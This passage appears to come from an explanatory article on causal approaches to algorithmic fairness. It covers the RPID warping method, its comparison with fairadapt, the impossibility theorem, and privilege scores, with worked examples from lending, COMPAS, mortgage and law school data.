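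A more fundamental criticism concerns causal reasoning about discrimination itself. A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, published before Bothmann's work on fairness, examines whether causal counterfactual methods are a plausible way to understand discrimination as a moral and legal wrong, and whether they are useful in practice for building fair systems. It treats path-specific methods as at least an attempt to represent how race is embedded in society and shapes people's experience, but does not conclude that they fully succeed.

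The FiND world avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to imagine a Black defendant as white. But it still depends on a causal graph in which ethnicity is one variable among others. If being Black in the United States partly means living with the effects of racism, it is unclear who the same defendant would be in a world without those effects, and so what their risk of reoffending would be.

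The division of labour between society and statisticians is also less clear in practice than in the paper. The rules for rent indexes are unusually detailed, with a list of lawful features and a separate regulation on the others. Even so, statisticians had to work out what "directly" means, and their interpretation affects what tenants pay. Many private decisions come with less guidance. If a bank defined merit as expected profit instead of the chance of repayment, a customer who often paid late and ran up charges could deserve a loan more than a punctual one, and favouring that customer would be consistent with the definition of fair treatment.

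Somebody also has to bear the cost of correcting for the past. Anna's chance of repaying is 86% in the FiND world but still 78% in the real world, because employers there pay her less. If the bank lends to 100 women like her, it should expect about 22 to default, not 14. The loss falls on the bank, or on its other customers through higher interest rates, rather than on the employers who underpaid the women. A default can also harm the borrower.

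By the definition in *What Is Fairness?*, the result is ordinary fair treatment because Anna has more merit than Ben in the FiND world, though it may look like affirmative action to Ben, who has the same income and gets no loan. *What Is Fairness?* leaves affirmative action to future work. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) compare the model's prediction for a person in the real world with the prediction in a fair world, and suggest using the difference to identify individuals who qualify for affirmative action. Anna's score would be 78 − 86 = −8 percentage points, and Ben's would be zero.

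## Measuring and removing the effects of protected attributes

Nobody can collect data from the FiND world, so researchers have to estimate it. In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker propose a method for this, called RPID. It *warps* the real data by replacing the values that the protected attribute has affected. The result is the *warped world*, an estimate of the FiND world.

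### How RPID warps data

RPID gives each woman the value that a man has at the same rank. A woman who earns more than most comparable women will have a warped income higher than that of most comparable men. Men are the reference group here, so their data are unchanged.

An analyst first draws a causal graph. Suppose gender and age both affect income, and gender doesn't affect age. RPID then warps income in five steps:

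1. Fit one model that predicts women's income from their age, and another for men. Suppose the predictions for 35-year-olds are €2,750 for women and €3,150 for men.
2. Subtract the prediction from each person's actual income to get their *residual*. A 35-year-old woman who earns €2,900 has a residual of €150.
3. Rank her residual among those of all the women. If there are five women, with residuals of −300, −100, 0, 150 and 250, hers is the fourth lowest.
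4. Find the residual at the same rank among the men. If the five men's residuals are −500, −200, 0, 300 and 400, it is €300.
5. Add this to the men's prediction for her age. Her warped income is 3,150 + 300 = €3,450.

Adding the €400 difference between the two predictions would have given her only €3,300. RPID adds €550 because men's incomes are more spread out in this example, so fourth place out of five is worth more among men.

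The analyst repeats these steps for every other variable that gender affects, including repayment, then trains an ordinary prediction model on the warped data without the gender column. To assess a new applicant, the bank warps her income and savings the same way and enters them into this model.

No data can confirm that a woman would keep her rank in a fair world. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker acknowledge that nobody can identify causal effects for individuals, so they call their approach "quasi-individual". Counterfactual fairness has a similar problem. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* that it relies on outcomes nobody can observe, so estimating it takes extra assumptions.

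Yes-or-no variables are especially hard to rank. If the graph contains only gender, age and whether someone has small savings, all women of the same age and savings category have the same residual, so nothing else about them affects their rank. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker used such a variable when they applied RPID to data on 1,000 German loan customers. The four women whose predictions rose most all had small savings in the real data and larger savings in the warped data. For one of them, aged 22, the predicted probability of being a good risk rose from 58% to 79%. A 57-year-old man's probability fell from 91% to 87%, although RPID had not changed his data, because the model trained on the warped data differed from the one trained on the real data.

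*What Is Fairness?* also uses warping, in an example based on COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending. One defendant, a 63-year-old man, has 23 prior offences in the real data and 15 in the warped data, and his predicted risk of reoffending falls from 0.83 to 0.30. The figure of 15 is an estimate of what his record would have been without the effects of the protected attribute, not a correction of an error in his file. The shorter record may not fully explain the lower risk, because a model trained on warped data has also learned from other people's altered records and outcomes.

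### Tests against a known fair world

To check whether RPID finds the right values, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker simulated loan data 1,000 times, both with and without the effects of gender. The data without those effects served as an exact FiND world for comparison. In the simulated real world, men's average predicted probability of being a good risk was 0.112 higher than women's. After warping, the average gap was −0.002, and in 95% of the runs it lay between −0.015 and 0.012.

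They compared RPID with *fairadapt*, which Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2020. Fairadapt also preserves ranks, but it estimates the whole distribution of each variable with a kind of random forest, while RPID needs only predictions and residuals. Fairadapt removed the difference just as well on average, leaving an average gap of 0.001, but its results varied about twice as much from run to run. RPID was also better at identifying which individuals gender had disadvantaged most. However, the setup favoured RPID, because its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data, while fairadapt ran on its default settings.

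Fairadapt constructs a "fair twin" for each person by changing the protected attribute, for example from female to male. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and others object that race and gender cannot be switched while the rest of the person stays the same. RPID avoids this objection because it changes only variables such as income. In practice the difference is small, since both methods take a woman's new income from the men's distribution. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) point out in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that an analyst can put the real gender back after fairadapt has changed the other variables.

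Both methods need the right causal graph. In another simulation, gender also affected applicants' age, but Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker deliberately omitted this effect from the graph. RPID then left a gap of 0.036, down from 0.172, and fairadapt left a gap of 0.056.

A remaining gap like this can alert an analyst to a mistake, but a gap of zero doesn't prove that the graph is right. Suppose the women who apply to a bank are younger than the men. If the analyst draws an arrow from gender to age, RPID will make the ages match and close the gap, whether or not gender causes the age difference.

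Boustani and Bothmann (2026) examine cases where the data lack a variable on the path from the protected attribute to the outcome, perhaps the quality of a person's schooling. They show that methods which adjust the outcome without this variable can remove the gap between groups and still rank individuals unfairly. Their own method estimates the missing variable from related data, and it seemed to improve the ranking in preliminary simulations and a study of law students.

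### Conflicts between metrics, and with accuracy

Some fairness metrics are incompatible with each other, and forcing a model to satisfy one often makes it less accurate. Leininger and colleagues argue that both problems disappear in the FiND world because all groups there have the same *base rate*, for example the same share of people who would repay a loan.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in group B would. In both groups, a bank's model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

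| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Approved applicants | 76 | 55 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 72 (95%) | 45 (82%) |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but it approves fewer people in group B, and a smaller share of those it approves repay. When base rates differ, an imperfect model that is of any use can't have both equal error rates and equal repayment rates among the people it approves. This is known as the *impossibility theorem*. If group B also had 80 people who would repay, the two columns would be identical and there would be no conflict.

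The conflict with accuracy has the same cause. If more men than women repaid in the past, a model that must give both groups the same average prediction will fit the records less well. The FiND world has no such difference, so predicting one makes the model less accurate there.

Leininger and colleagues trained 11 models on simulated real-world data, each with a larger penalty than the last for any gap between the groups' average predictions. They measured performance by how often a model ranks a person with a positive outcome above a person with a negative one. Models with smaller gaps performed worse on real-world test data, but better on data from the simulated FiND world and on data processed with RPID or fairadapt.

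They repeated the test with 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. In the real data, the groups differed by up to 19 percentage points on four fairness metrics. After processing with either method, they differed by at most 2.5 points. The performance score fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.712 with fairadapt and to 0.713 with RPID. These scores are not directly comparable because each measures how well a model predicts the outcomes of its own world.

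The argument depends almost entirely on equal base rates, which the FiND world has by definition. Leininger and colleagues write that this assumption can be justified if differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. If some of the difference has a cause that society accepts, an analyst should leave that part in, but then the base rates will usually differ and the conflicts return. They note that *What Is Fairness?* also gives an alternative definition of the FiND world that allows such exceptions, but they leave its consequences to future work.

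A lender also can't avoid the conflict by measuring accuracy in another world, because its income depends on who repays in the real world. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, still treat the problem as a balance between the decision-maker's interests and fairness to groups, which describes the lender's position better.

The Wisconsin test is also weak evidence that the processed data resemble a fair world, because data can pass it as long as the groups have similar outcomes. The data would probably pass even if a program had changed randomly chosen rejections of Black applicants to approvals until the groups' approval rates matched.

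An approximation of the FiND world may not even satisfy the metrics. In the simulations for the RPID paper, an average of 1.4 out of five metrics were within about 5% of equality before warping, and 4.7 were after women's data were warped to the men's level. When Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker warped men's data to the women's level instead, the average was only 2.5, although in theory both directions remove the effect of gender. They attribute the weaker result to the smaller number of women in the data and recommend warping the smaller group towards the larger one.

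### Privilege scores

An auditor can also use the warped data to measure how much a protected attribute has helped or harmed someone. This measure, the *privilege score*, is the real-world prediction minus the fair-world one, as in Anna's −8 points. In the 2025 preprint of *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues illustrate it with Amina, a fictional mortgage applicant. The bank's model gives her a 0.30 probability of repaying, and the bank rejects her. In a world without gender discrimination, her probability would be 0.97, so her score is −0.67.

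*Privilege score contributions* divide this number among the paths in the causal graph. In Amina's case, gender affects whether a person has a science or technology degree and whether they have a leadership role. The method replaces her real values for these two features with warped ones, one at a time, and records how the bank's prediction changes.

The order of the replacements can affect how much of the change is attributed to each one. Suppose replacing her degree first raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.57, and then replacing her job raises it to 0.67. In the opposite order, replacing her job raises it to 0.44, and then replacing her degree raises it to 0.67. The degree accounts for 0.27 in one order and 0.23 in the other, and the method uses the average, 0.25. The job accounts for 0.12 on average. These averages are called *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they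 are used to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

The two paths explain 0.37 of Amina's disadvantage. The other 0.30 appears when the analyst replaces the bank's model with one trained on warped data. It could be due to direct discrimination or to a path through a variable missing from the data. The bank could argue that someone's career is a legitimate reason for a higher credit risk, but this would not explain the remaining 0.30. Under the strict definition of the FiND world, the argument would fail for the 0.37 as well.

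Bothmann and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by repeating the whole procedure on random resamples of the data. Amina's 95% interval runs from −0.90 to −0.55. In simulations with 1,000 people, the 90% intervals for individual scores were about 0.29 wide on average, so moderate disadvantages would often be hard to distinguish from none. Resampling doesn't correct a wrong graph. When the graph was missing an arrow, the intervals for one part of the score (the general difference between the real and warped worlds) contained the true value only 31% of the time.

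### Mortgages and law school

Bothmann and colleagues then applied privilege scores to US mortgage applications from 2022. They predicted whether the lender granted the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. The last column below compares applicants with the same sex, age group, loan amount, loan purpose and debt category.

| Area | White minus non-white approval rate | Average score of non-white applicants | Difference in score associated with race |
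|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 24.0 points | −24.9 points | 22 points |
| Wisconsin | 10.3 points | −10.2 points | 10 points |
| New York County | 3.7 points | −3.9 points | 4 points |

Bothmann and colleagues conclude that racial bias is about twice as high in Louisiana as in Wisconsin and five times as high as in New York. But the average scores are almost the same as the simple differences in approval rates, because practically the whole difference between the groups counts as an effect of race in the graph. An auditor would therefore learn little more from the average scores than from comparing approval rates.

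In Louisiana, the loan amount accounts for 3.3 points of the 24.9-point gap, the loan's purpose for 2.4 and the applicant's debt for 1.0. The data don't explain the other 18.3 points. Bothmann and colleagues write that unobserved features or direct discrimination could be the cause. Their analysis doesn't include credit history, for example, so it can't distinguish a biased lender from one that rejected people for poor credit.

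The results for law school are clearer. Among 22,407 students, 77.8% of Black students and 95.9% of the others passed the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. The average score of Black students was −14.9 points. Differences in Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores accounted for 11.1 of those points and undergraduate grades for 2.2. Bothmann and colleagues infer that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. This follows only if a higher LSAT score itself helps people pass the bar exam. If the test mainly reflects the quality of students' earlier education, coaching them for it could raise their scores without preparing them better for the bar exam.

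The individual scores, which are meant for affirmative action, are less trustworthy than the averages. The lowest score in Louisiana belongs to a non-white woman who wanted $85,000 to buy a home. Her predicted chance of approval is 18% in the real world and 100% in the warped world. The data record the purpose of a loan as 1 for buying a home and 0 for anything else, and warping changed hers from 1 to 0.24. In New York, warping changed an older non-white woman's loan amount from $15,000 to minus $84,770.

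No real mortgage has these values. White applicants also keep their original zeros and ones, so a purpose of 0.24 reveals that an applicant is not white. A model trained on the warped data could use such values to identify the group that warping is supposed to hide. In the extreme cases that Bothmann and colleagues list for fairadapt, all loan purposes are zero or one and all amounts are positive, so fairadapt may be the safer choice on these data even though RPID did better in the simulations.

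In *Attacking Counterfactually Fair Transformations*, Rittel and Bothmann attacked transformations designed for counterfactual fairness, gaining accuracy but reducing individual fairness. RPID has a different aim, so their result does not establish that it is open to the same attack.

The mortgage and law school figures come from the February 2025 preprint. For the version presented at FAccT in June 2026, Bothmann and colleagues added a test of whether real-world privilege is statistically significant, and *multi-PS*, a method that trains fairer models by minimizing privilege scores alongside the model's other objectives. This kind of training could build any errors in the estimated fair world, such as the negative loan, into the model.
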